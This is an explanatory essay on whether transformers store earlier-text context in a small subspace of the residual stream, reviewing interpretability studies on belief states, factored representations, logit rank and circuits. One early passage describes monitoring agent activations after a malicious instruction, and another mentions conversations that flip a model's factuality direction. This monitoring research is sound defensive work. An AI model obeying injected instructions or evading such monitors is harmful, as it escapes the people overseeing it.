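# Whether transformers keep context in a small subspace of the residual stream

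## What it means for context to persist in the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Good predictions often depend on information from much earlier in the text, such as its language, its subject, or how many items of a list have already appeared. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token at every layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, and one of its open questions is how these vectors carry information about earlier text. The information may fill a small, fixed part of the vector space, it may need most of that space, or it may largely remain at the tokens where it first appeared. In Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google whose vectors have 2,304 dimensions,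 a mid-2026 experiment traced most of the slow variation from token to token to about 31 directions, a result that any answer must be able to explain.

If transformers keep context in a small subspace, people who oversee language models could monitor that subspace for signs of trouble, edit it, or subtract it before applying other tools, which must currently detect short-lived features against a background of context.

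Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the monitoring use in Gemma-2-2B. They started from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation (any vector inside the network) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They gave each of the 16,384 dictionary entries, or features, a running state that fades at a learned rate. At each token, the new state is λ times the old state plus (1 − λ) times the feature's current activation. After training, λ was small for most features, so their states fade quickly, but large for a few. They then replayed transcripts in which an AI agent had encountered a malicious instruction, trained a linear classifier at the last token of the untrusted text, and applied the same classifier up to 350 tokens later. Accuracy fell towards chance with ordinary SAE features and with the faster-fading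 half of the new features, but held up better with the slowest-fading 1%.

However, part of that memory comes from the tool, whose running state is built to carry old activations forward whether or not the language model does. Luo and colleagues suspect that both the tool and the model contribute. The experiment is therefore better evidence that slow features help a monitor than evidence of where the model keeps context.

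In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) predicted part of each activation from the activations before it and subtracted that part. They then fit sparse features to the remainder, which is the part that is new at the current token.

### How information moves between tokens

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of the transformer that much later work follows. A token's vector starts as its embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the residual stream at any layer equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. A layer has two blocks. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. The attention block combines positions, and it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. In the notation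 of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each head adds to position i the sum

Σ a_ij x_j W_OV, over all positions j ≤ i

where x_j is the residual stream at position j in the layer below and W_OV is a learned matrix that selects and re-encodes part of it. The weights a_ij are positive and add up to one. They depend on how well a "query" vector at position i matches a "key" vector at position j.

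Attention is therefore the only path between positions inside the network. When the vector for the 500th token enters the first layer, it contains nothing about the content of the previous 499 tokens. Attention heads in the first 12 layers must add any information about them that the vector contains at layer 12, and they must do so again for the 501st token. When Elhage and colleagues write that information persists in a subspace until some layer deletes it, they mean that it persists from layer to layer at a single token. Persistence from token to token is different, because a transformer does not pass a vector from one position to the next at the same layer. From here on, "persistent information" means information about earlier text that an observer can read from the activations at many successive tokens, whether the model maintains it or recomputes it each time.

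A recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design, passes a vector from one token to the next. This hidden state has a fixed size and is computed from the previous state and the current token, so everything the network retains has to fit in it. A transformer instead stores, at each layer, a key and a value for every earlier token, where the value is the part of x_j that attention passes on. This key-value cache gains one entry per layer with each new token, so *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as an RNN whose state has no size limit. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the cache as the memory of the whole sequence and the final-layer residual stream as a summary of only the current step.

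The keys and values in the cache are fixed projections of the residual stream at the token they belong to. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) shows that a program can discard them and recompute them without error from one residual vector per token. On the model Gemma 3-4B, that vector takes up 5 KB, compared with 136 KB for the keys and values. The cache therefore contains no information about an earlier token that is missing from the residual stream at that token. The dispute is over whether the context is in the current token's vectors or in those of the tokens where the information came up.

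### Directions, subspaces and superposition

A direction is one axis in the space of activations. The inner product of the residual stream with a unit vector u along that axis gives one number per token. A linear probe is a direction fitted so that this number predicts some label. A direction need not line up with any coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that acts on it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so individual coordinates have no special status.

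A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some directions. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors, projecting out their subspace means replacing x with x − UUᵀx. This removes the components of x along those k directions and leaves its components along all perpendicular directions unchanged. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated axes in a set of activations and ranks them by variance. Elhage and colleagues applied PCA to the token embeddings of large models and found that the embeddings were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for what later layers add.

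*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed with small trained networks that a model can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works when few features are active at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with five features in a plane, their directions 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading either one gives about 1.31 instead of 1, because the reading also picks up cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of the other. The number of directions whose pairwise overlap stays below a fixed limit grows exponentially with the dimension. A 31-dimensional subspace could therefore hold more than 31 topics, provided any one text has only a few of them.

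### Constants, drift and updated variables

Some persistent information is a document constant, which keeps one value throughout a text, as its language usually does. Other persistent information is an updated variable, which changes as the text proceeds, like a running count or the state of a chess game.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose wrapped to a fixed width of between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicts the breaks with high probability. The line width is a document constant, while the number of characters since the last newline is an updated variable that increases with every token and resets at every newline. The model represents both, and attention heads compare them to estimate how much room is left on the line.

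Subject matter falls between these cases because it drifts or changes occasionally. Luo and colleagues spliced exam questions from different fields into one sequence and found that a linear probe on their slowest features identified the current field nearly as well as a probe on features chosen using the labels. The running state contributes to this result too. But they also tested standard SAEs, which process each token separately and so have no memory of their own. After a feature became active, the residual stream stayed elevated along that feature's direction over the following tokens, and the elevation faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences stitched together from sentences of different documents. This result does concern the language model's own activations, and it suggests that a coherent document affects the residual stream beyond the current sentence.

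Information can persist in the residual stream even if its value changes quickly. For example, the character count is available at every token of a line, but it changes at almost every one.

### One model for the competing hypotheses

Let x_t be the residual stream at token t in some chosen layer, a vector of d numbers. A simple linear model splits it in two:

x_t = A s_t + e_t

The vector s_t holds the values of k persistent variables. The matrix A, with d rows and k columns, assigns each variable a direction that is the same for every text. The vector e_t holds everything else, including the current word, its grammatical role and the model's prediction of the next word. A document constant is an entry of s_t that stays fixed, a topic is one that changes occasionally, and a count is one that changes according to a rule.

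In this model, only the subspace spanned by the columns of A has a definite meaning. Replacing s_t with M⁻¹s_t and A with AM, for any invertible matrix M, gives exactly the same activations, so a claim about the size of k is easier to test than a claim about what each of the k variables represents.

Compact storage is the hypothesis that k is much smaller than d, with dozens of persistent variables in a space of thousands of dimensions. If this is true, projecting out the columns of A removes all the persistent information in the layer in one step. It also removes any part of e_t that lies in the same subspace, so it can damage more than context.

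The simplest alternative is the same model with a large k. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, at fixed positions across many texts. It rose steadily with position, as one would expect if a model accumulates more distinct information as it reads. Their estimate covers the entire activation, including e_t, so it does not give a value for k.

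Another rival hypothesis lets A vary with the kind of text c, so that x_t = A_c s_t + e_t. Contracts might use one set of ten directions and Python files another. Context in any single text would then occupy only ten dimensions, but 200 kinds of text with ten separate directions each would take up 2,000 dimensions in total, and a subspace fitted to web pages could miss most of what persists in a proof. The J-space, which Anthropic researchers describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, has a similar structure. It has one direction per vocabulary token, and pushing the residual stream along that direction makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only a fairly small number of these directions are strongly active at a time, but there are more of them than there are dimensions, and together they may span the whole residual stream.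 Having few active directions at each token therefore does not mean that projecting out one small subspace would remove them all.

A direction can also stay in place while its meaning changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or comes to describe itself as a god. The two kinds of answer swapped sides along the direction for questions on the topic of the conversation, but not for generic science questions. This finding is consistent with a fixed A, but not with fixed labels on the entries of s_t.

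The linear model would also fail if the encoding were nonlinear, with the activation depending on a variable through a curve, x_t = g(s_t) + e_t. Claude 3.5 Haiku encodes the character count this way. Gurnee and colleagues argue that 150 perpendicular directions for 150 possible counts would be wasteful, and that a single direction would not keep the counts far enough apart. A linear probe predicts the count well (R² of 0.985 after the first layer), but the counts are not arranged along a line. When the researchers averaged the layer-2 residual stream separately for each count, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six PCA axes captured 95% of their variance. One quantity thus uses six dimensions, more than the linear model would suggest but still very few.

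Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the model uses this subspace. Deleting its leading axes raised the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the average for one character count with the average for another within the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) applies a similar test to the open model Llama-3.1-8B, comparing deletion of the top three PCA axes at layer 5 with deletion of a random three-dimensional subspace. Curvature is therefore an argument against compact storage only if the curves wind through many dimensions, or if a great many curves lie in separate subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a subspace found through PCA may be in superposition with many other features, which is a concern well beyond counting. They think this risk is smaller in their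 own case because the character count subspace is densely active, which leaves less room for sharing.

The remaining possibility is that s_t contains little because most context stays where it arose. A name from the first page would remain in the vectors of the tokens that spell it, and attention would retrieve it when it is needed later. Relaying it from token to token would use at least one layer per step. Oren and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Once the cache reached a set size, they dropped the entry with the lowest attention weight at every step. With one eighth of the full cache, the models predicted the text of books almost as well as before (within 0.4 points of perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error), but they needed half of it for questions about details in scientific papers. Specific facts, at least, seem to depend on many of the original tokens remaining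 available. The experiment doesn't show how much context the later tokens had already absorbed.

### Many coordinates, one dimension

Information can occupy a one-dimensional subspace of the residual stream and still be spread over hundreds of coordinates. None of these hypotheses is about the number of coordinates involved.

Suppose that a binary attribute, such as whether a text is formal, shifts each of 400 coordinates by 0.1 standard deviations, and that the remaining variation in each coordinate is independent, normally distributed noise. With one coordinate, a threshold halfway between the two classes is right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. If we sum all 400, the shifts add up to 400 × 0.1 = 40, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to √400 = 20. The two classes are now 2 standard deviations apart, and the halfway threshold is right about 84% of the time.

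| What an observer can use | Distance between classes, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 0.1 | 52% |
| Sum of 100 coordinates | 1.0 | 69% |
| Sum of 300 coordinates | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sum of all 400 coordinates | 2.0 | 84% |
| All 400, after projecting out the direction of the sum | 0 | 50% |

Deleting coordinates does little to hide the attribute. Removing 100 of the 400 lowers the accuracy from 84% to 81%. But projecting out the one direction that gives all 400 equal weight hides the attribute completely, because what remains is noise with the same distribution in both classes. Rotating the space to make that direction the first axis would put the "distributed" attribute in a single coordinate.

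This accuracy depends heavily on the noise being independent across coordinates. If the noise in every pair of coordinates had a correlation of just 0.01, the noise in the sum would more than double and the accuracy would fall to about 67%, though the attribute would still occupy one direction.

If nineteen more attributes each have their own pattern of positive and negative shifts over the same 400 coordinates, all 400 take part in representing all twenty attributes, but the subspace has only k = 20 dimensions. Evidence that context is spread over many neurons therefore doesn't count against its being stored in a small subspace. The hypotheses differ on how many persistent variables there are, whether their directions stay the same from one text to the next, and how much of the context is in the current token's vector.

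## The case for compact storage from prediction theory and circuit studies

A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it needs only the information in earlier text that bears on later text, which can be much less than the text itself contains. Two long weather reports with hardly a sentence in common may lead to nearly the same expectations about what comes next, and a model that mapped both to nearly the same vector would lose little accuracy. Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives exact counts of the dimensions needed to represent this information. Researchers have compared those counts with the activations of small trained transformers.

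### What a predictor has to remember

Suppose that a hidden Markov model (HMM) generates the text. At each step, the HMM emits a token and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states, so the reader can only assign a probability to each state. This probability distribution, called the belief state, contains everything that the tokens so far imply about later tokens.

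*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the three places in the cycle. A reader who joins at an unknown place gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random bit is a 1 only half the time. The reader therefore expects the random bit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. A second 1 rules out the fixed 0, and from then on the reader knows the place in the cycle exactly.

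In general, if the row vector η holds the current probabilities and the next token is x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entry in row i, column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A belief over n states takes n − 1 numbers to specify, because the last probability follows from the others. This count does not grow with the length of the text, so a belief about the cycle above takes two numbers whether the model has read ten tokens or ten thousand.

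A belief state contains more information than a prediction of the next token. In the cyclic process, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start, when the reader knows nothing, and after the tokens 0 and 1, when the reader knows that the random bit comes next. But in the second case, the token after the random bit is certain to be 0. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would treat the two situations alike and predict less well one token later. Training for next-token prediction therefore also favours keeping information that becomes useful only later.

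The theory puts weaker constraints on where a transformer keeps this information. An RNN that predicts as well as possible must have the whole belief state in its hidden state, whereas a transformer can recompute it at every token from the key-value cache. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and hypothesize that the belief state is present at every token, spread over the layers.

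The theory also sets only a minimum on the information a transformer keeps. Suppose a coin toss early in a text determines the next ten tokens but no later ones. An optimal predictor can discard the outcome after those ten tokens, but a transformer with spare dimensions can keep it without predicting any worse. Activations may therefore still contain information that is no longer useful.

### Reading belief states from activations

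To test the hypothesis, Shai, Marzen and their co-authors trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, a pattern that would be hard to produce by accident. The researchers recorded the 64-dimensional residual stream for all possible inputs and calculated the correct belief state for each. They then used linear regression to predict the belief state b from the activation a, finding the matrix W and offset c that best satisfied b ≈ Wa + c. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane of the final layer.

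The fractal became sharper over training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the rest. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the regression send every activation to the centre of the triangle. Regression therefore cannot extract the fractal from arbitrary 64-dimensional data.

This experiment shows that the information is linearly readable, but it is weak evidence that the model stores it compactly. A belief over three states has two degrees of freedom, so a linear map from the activations to the belief reads at most two dimensions, however many the model uses to represent the process. Finding that number requires measuring the dimensionality of the activations themselves.

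In a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both, several belief states share the same next-token prediction. The regression failed on each single layer but succeeded on the concatenated activations of all layers. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95) far better than they matched differences in next-token predictions (0.31). The model thus kept information that the next prediction did not require, but a search for a small persistent subspace in one layer would have missed part of that information.

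The processes in these experiments had three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so that a model could hold only a compressed form of it. Prediction theory therefore favours compact storage only if there is some further reason why the belief state for real text would compress well.

### Parts that a model can store separately

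One possible reason transformers could store context compactly is that text has aspects that vary more or less independently. Suppose five aspects of a text each have three possible states. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a probability distribution over them generally takes 242 numbers to specify. But if the aspects are independent given the tokens so far, the probability of any combination is the product of five separate probabilities, so ten numbers, two per aspect, determine the whole distribution.

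A joint representation of N parts with d₁, d₂, …, d_N states needs (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions. A factored representation, which gives each part its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, needs only (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

| Independent three-state parts | Dimensions, joint | Dimensions, factored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
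| 15 | 14,348,906 | 30 |

When the parts are independent, the joint representation contains no more information than the factored one. With five parts, the points of the joint representation lie on a curved ten-dimensional surface that spans all 242 dimensions, so PCA can distinguish it from the factored representation.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences with five such parts. Three were Mess3 processes. The other two belonged to a more general class with no finite set of hidden states, but their predictive states also take two numbers each, so the counts of 242 and 10 still apply. At each step the model received one of 432 tokens, one for each combination of the five parts' outputs, and nothing in the training data indicated that the parts existed.

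In a model with 120 dimensions, PCA needed about 100 axes to capture 95% of the variance before training and 11 afterwards. A factored representation would need 10 by the same measure, and a joint one would need 135. The result was similar in a model with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint representation, and with sequences of 101 tokens instead of 8.

The researchers also checked that the five parts had separate subspaces. They varied one part's output while holding the other four fixed, then applied PCA to the resulting activations. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total, and the pooled activations needed 12, so the subspaces barely overlapped.

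Two features of this setup make the result less informative about persistence in real models. First, each part's belief state in these processes corresponds one to one with the prediction of that part's next output, so the 11 dimensions could describe what comes next just as well as what came before. Second, the tokens are built from five small alphabets, and the trained embedding table has only about 12 non-negligible dimensions, so much of the compactness is present before any attention head brings in context.

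Shai and colleagues also did not intervene on the subspaces. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds such a test for transformers trained on the output of interacting agents. Its patching experiments substitute beliefs inside the network, and the results indicate that the model's computation depends on the factored beliefs. In one setup, a linear map recovered both agents' belief states with an R² of at least 0.998 after training, but the same method reached at least 0.83 before training. Even random attention weights mix earlier tokens into the current vector, and a regression can use that mixture to predict the belief states. A high R² for context is therefore meaningful only in comparison with an untrained network.

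How much these results support compact storage in a full-sized language model depends on the number of parts. A 31-dimensional subspace has room for 15 independent three-state parts in perpendicular subspaces, but a thousand such parts would take up 2,000 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. Factoring reduces the number of dimensions needed to track many aspects of a text at once, but the total may still be large. It depends on the structure of language and how much of that structure the model tracks, which experiments on synthetic data with five parts cannot determine.

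### When independence fails

Processes can influence each other and still have an exact factored representation. Shai and colleagues also arranged the five processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the outputs of those before it. Because the tokens reveal those outputs, beliefs about each process can still be updated separately, and 10 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the trained model's activations.

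Factoring loses information when the tokens leave the parts correlated. Consider two hidden bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half the time, a token gives the true values of both bits, and otherwise it gives a random pair. After the token "1, 1", the probability that both bits are 1 is 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has a probability of 0.125. Each bit alone is 1 with probability 0.75. A model that stored only these two probabilities, one for each bit, would calculate the probability of both being 1 as 0.75² ≈ 0.56. If it then learned that A is 0, it would leave the probability that B is 0 at 0.25, when it should rise to 0.5 because the token must have been random.

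The researchers added the same kind of noise to the five-part data by replacing between 0.1% and 50% of tokens at random. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although a joint representation would have allowed better predictions. With up to 5% noise, the activations stayed close to ten dimensions. At higher levels they spread into more dimensions as training continued, but even at 50% the distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

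Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factoring, and suggest that it probably extends to larger models. The early collapse supports the existence of this preference. But even if the preference extends to larger models, the later expansion makes it a weaker argument for compact storage. Developers train language models for a very long time on text whose aspects are unlikely to be exactly independent, and if correlations between those aspects improve prediction even slightly, continued training could add dimensions for them.

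### Document type as a hidden state

A training corpus is a mixture of sources, such as forum threads, instruction manuals and legal filings. A document's source is a document constant, a hidden state that the generating process sets once and never changes. Statisticians call such a process nonergodic, meaning that one long sample never shows everything it can produce. Ray, Riechers and Shai of the research group Simplex derived what optimal prediction requires in this case in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026).

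Their simplest example has two coins with different biases. Someone secretly picks one and tosses it repeatedly. If the coins land heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and are equally likely to be picked, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. After five more heads than tails, the odds are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1 in favour of the first coin, a probability of 88%. The reader's belief is this single probability, which moves a lot at first and usually settles near 0 or 1. A property that stays constant throughout a document can therefore produce a signal that varies over the opening tokens, because the reader's belief about it changes.

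Real sources also have hidden states of their own. For two sources A and B, the belief state consists of two blocks placed side by side:

(w_A η_A, w_B η_B)

The weights w_A and w_B are the probabilities of the two sources and add up to one. η_A and η_B are the beliefs about the hidden state within each source. As the evidence for A grows, A's block expands to full size and B's shrinks towards zero.

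Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on two Mess3 processes with different settings. Both processes used the same three tokens, so no single token revealed the source. With six hidden states across the two processes, the belief state has five dimensions. A linear map from the residual stream recovered it on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The next-token prediction has only two dimensions, so the activations must contain more than that prediction. This is better evidence for persistent information than the five-part experiment, but both rely on regression without interventions. The pattern here was also clearest when the network's weights started out small.

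The geometry only partly supports compact storage. Each source's weight is the sum of the entries in its block, so a linear probe can read it along one direction. For K sources, K − 1 directions would be enough to read the document type, and the values along them would change slowly once the type was clear. Compact storage predicts a small, slowly changing subspace of this kind.

But the beliefs within each source occupy their own block of dimensions, so the total number of dimensions grows with the number of sources, and the directions in use change with the kind of text, as in the rival hypothesis. Ray and colleagues themselves expect activations to consist of many multidimensional subspaces, with only a few active at a time. Real sources presumably share much of their structure, which would lower the total, but nobody has measured by how much.

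The block structure would also make document type hard to delete. If the blocks lie in perpendicular subspaces, projecting out the K − 1 directions prevents a linear probe from recovering the weights. But the activations would still vary within the active source's block and stay near zero in the others, so a nonlinear probe could still identify the source.

### Low rank in a language model's outputs

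The experiments described so far used synthetic data. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a small predictive state in models trained on real text, using only the models' outputs. A logit is the score a model computes for each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

They arranged the logits in a matrix. Each row represents a history h, which is a passage the model has read. Each column represents a future f, which is a possible continuation, paired with a token z. The entry is the logit of z after the model has read h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A row therefore describes how one history affects predictions at many later points. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, and usually kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which gives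 rows of about 500,000 entries.

If this matrix has rank r, every row is a linear combination of the same r rows, so r numbers per history are enough to predict all the futures. For the next token, the architecture bounds the rank because the logits are a linear function of the final residual vector. It gives no such bound for longer futures, where the rank could in principle grow exponentially with their length.

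The matrices were approximately low-rank, but without a clear cut-off. Their singular values, which measure how much each successive dimension contributes, fall off as a power law, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α). For the open model OLMo-7B, α is about 0.536. When α is above 1/2, some fixed rank achieves any given relative error however large the matrix becomes, while below 1/2 the required rank grows with the matrix. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1B had an exponent of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

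The exponent α is only slightly above 1/2. In a very large matrix that followed the law exactly, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation would shrink in proportion to r^(1/2 − α), which is r^(−0.036) for OLMo-7B. Halving the error would require a rank more than 200 million times as large. Golowich and colleagues also found that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures. Errors in the predicted probabilities can shrink faster than errors in the matrix, so they measured the probability errors directly for ranks between 5 and 500. These errors also declined as a power law, with no rank at which the approximation suddenly became complete. The result gives no number to compare with the 31 slow directions in Gemma-2-2B.

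Still, a linear summary of the history captures a good deal. The researchers wrote a target prompt as a weighted sum of nonsense histories made by shuffling tokens. They then generated text by applying the same weights to the logits that OLMo-1B computed after each nonsense history. Over 15 tokens, these predictions were closer to the model's real ones than the predictions it made when given only the last five tokens. The continuations usually reflected the content of the target prompt, even though the model had not processed that prompt while generating them.

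Golowich and colleagues also proved that a model has exact rank d if and only if a simple recurrent system with a d-dimensional state can reproduce it. The system multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current token and position, then computes the next logits as a linear function of the result. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this near-equivalence and stresses that the low-rank structure is much stronger in the logits than in the probabilities.

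This theorem concerns what a small recurrent system could do and doesn't establish how a transformer does it. A transformer that carried the topic forward in ten dimensions and one that recomputed it from earlier tokens at every step could produce identical logits, and so identical matrices. For example, the histories in the study's matrix for Mamba-1.4B had linear relationships similar to those in the transformers' matrices, even though Mamba stores the past in a fixed-size recurrent state instead of a key-value cache.

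The activations can also have a higher or lower rank than the logits. Activations may contain old information that no longer affects any prediction, which adds to their rank but not to that of the logits. Nonlinear layers can also give the logits the higher rank. Suppose the activations hold one number s, and the logits for 100 different futures are cos(s), cos(2s), ..., cos(100s). These functions are linearly independent, so the logit matrix has rank 100 while the activations have one dimension.

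### Small subspaces inside working circuits

Studies of individual circuits address the question more directly because they examine activations in models trained on ordinary text. The line-break study of Claude 3.5 Haiku makes the clearest case for a variable that the model updates, because substituting activations within six dimensions provided causal evidence that the model uses a compact character count.

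But this evidence covers only one variable in one task. Five such counts, at six dimensions each, would fill 30 dimensions if their subspaces did not overlap. A model that also tracked quantities like bracket depth, list position and sentence length this way would soon need more than 30, unless it reused dimensions for variables that are rarely active together.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that attention heads in earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, and heads in later layers read them from there. In GPT-2, one such subspace has three dimensions and helps the model select an item from a list in the prompt. By breaking down the heads' weight matrices into their main components, they could predict which heads interact across layers without running the model on any text.

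Because the channel is small, the items in a long list crowd the subspace, and the model has trouble copying the right one. We would expect these errors if the model depends on a few dimensions for this purpose. If it had spread the same information over hundreds of directions, a longer list should have caused less interference.

But this channel runs from layer to layer and helps later heads copy information from the context. The items can stay at the tokens where they appeared, while the small subspace holds only what the model needs to find the right one. A model can therefore need a low-dimensional subspace to use context even when it stores most of that context elsewhere.

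## The case for many dimensions and changing directions

The circuit studies found three dimensions that help a model pick an item from a list and six that count characters. But a language model handles much more than lists and line breaks, and it has to keep track of different things in different texts. A contract has parties, defined terms and a governing law. A recipe has ingredients and a number of servings, and a program has variables, data types and a style of indentation. Suppose a model can represent 1,000 such attributes, each along its own direction, and ten of them matter in any one text. Each text then needs ten dimensions for context, but a large collection of texts needs 1,000.

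### What crowding costs

The attributes could still share a small subspace through superposition, but the model would then read them less accurately. In a space of k dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors typically has a size of about 1/√k. When ten attributes are active at strength 1, a linear readout of an inactive attribute should give 0, but it picks up interference with a standard deviation of about √(10/k). The table shows how many of the 990 inactive attributes would have readouts above a threshold of 0.5 and so look active.

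| Dimensions available (k) | Standard deviation of the interference | Inactive attributes that look active |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.57 | about 190 |
| 100 | 0.32 | about 56 |
| 300 | 0.18 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | almost none |

Learned directions can interfere less than random ones, and nonlinear layers can suppress some of the errors, so 31 dimensions may hold more than the table suggests. Still, a model with 2,304 dimensions would gain accuracy by using several hundred of them for context.

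Supporters of compact storage can reply that some attributes matter much more than others. If language, genre and subject shape most predictions, a few dozen directions could carry most of the useful context while rarer attributes share the rest of the space. The two sides would then disagree about how much of the context lies in those rarer attributes.

### Overlap with earlier tokens

If more attributes become relevant as a text goes on, activations from different texts should differ in more ways at later positions. The rise in intrinsic dimension that Lubana and colleagues measured fits this prediction. For each position, they scaled every activation to length 1 and computed

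d_eff = 1 / (average squared inner product between activations from different texts)

This equals k when the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. In a control that shuffled the positions within each text, the estimate stayed nearly constant along the sequence.

However, the estimate depends heavily on how much of each activation is common to all texts. Suppose that 70% of each activation's squared length lies along one direction shared by every text, and that the rest spreads evenly over 1,000 other directions. The estimate is then about 2. If the shared part falls to 50%, the estimate doubles to about 4, although the activations still use the same 1,001 directions. A rising estimate can therefore mean that the activations for different texts have become less alike, even if they use no new directions.

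In a second measurement, Lubana and colleagues projected the activation at each token onto the subspace spanned by the activations at the preceding tokens in the same text. With 500 preceding tokens, the projection retained up to 80% of the variance. They measured this variance across texts, after subtracting the average over texts, so it fully includes differences in properties that stay the same throughout a text, such as its language.

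This result needs the baseline they plot next to it, because any 500 vectors could span a good part of the space. If activations were unrelated to each other and varied equally in all directions, the projection would still retain 500/2,304 = 22% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 500/4,096 = 12% in Llama-3.1-8B. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and 500 vectors from unrelated texts would also cover many of the high-variance directions, so the overlap between unrelated texts could be well above 22%.

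The size of this chance overlap strongly affects the conclusion. Let B be the share of variance that unrelated vectors would capture, and let p be the share that persists within a text. If the projection captures all of the persistent part and a share B of the rest, the total is p + (1 − p)B. If that total is 80%, the persistent share is about 74% when B is 22%, but only 50% when B is 60%. Neither figure determines how many dimensions the persistent part needs, because one constant vector added to every token of a text would lie in the span of the earlier tokens, just as 300 separate attributes would.

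Overlap is also easier to achieve than prediction, because the projection chooses its 500 coefficients to match the very activation that it approximates. The method that Lubana and colleagues use to separate predictable from new information, called Temporal Feature Analysis, has less freedom. An attention module takes the current activation as its query and the earlier ones as its keys, and it outputs a code z_p. A learned dictionary D turns this code into the predictable part of the activation, Dz_p, and a sparse code z_n describes the remainder, so that

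x_t ≈ D(z_p + z_n)

On Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction by vector length, but on its own it explained only 11–17% of the variance, compared with 64–66% for the novel part. A version trained without the novel part explained 29–40%. Lubana and colleagues account for the difference in roughly this way: a component can be long and still explain little variance if it changes little from token to token. Much of the stable part of an activation may therefore be a large offset that hardly varies and needs few dimensions.

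Some of their results support the premise that each text uses only a few attributes. For single texts, the attention patterns of the trained module had very low rank, and narrowing its queries, keys and values barely affected the reconstruction. In short stories, the predictable codes were similar within an event and changed when the next one began. Compact storage also predicts low rank within a single text, so this evidence doesn't favour either side. The two hypotheses' predictions differ only for a large and varied collection of texts.

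### Timescales of a few tokens

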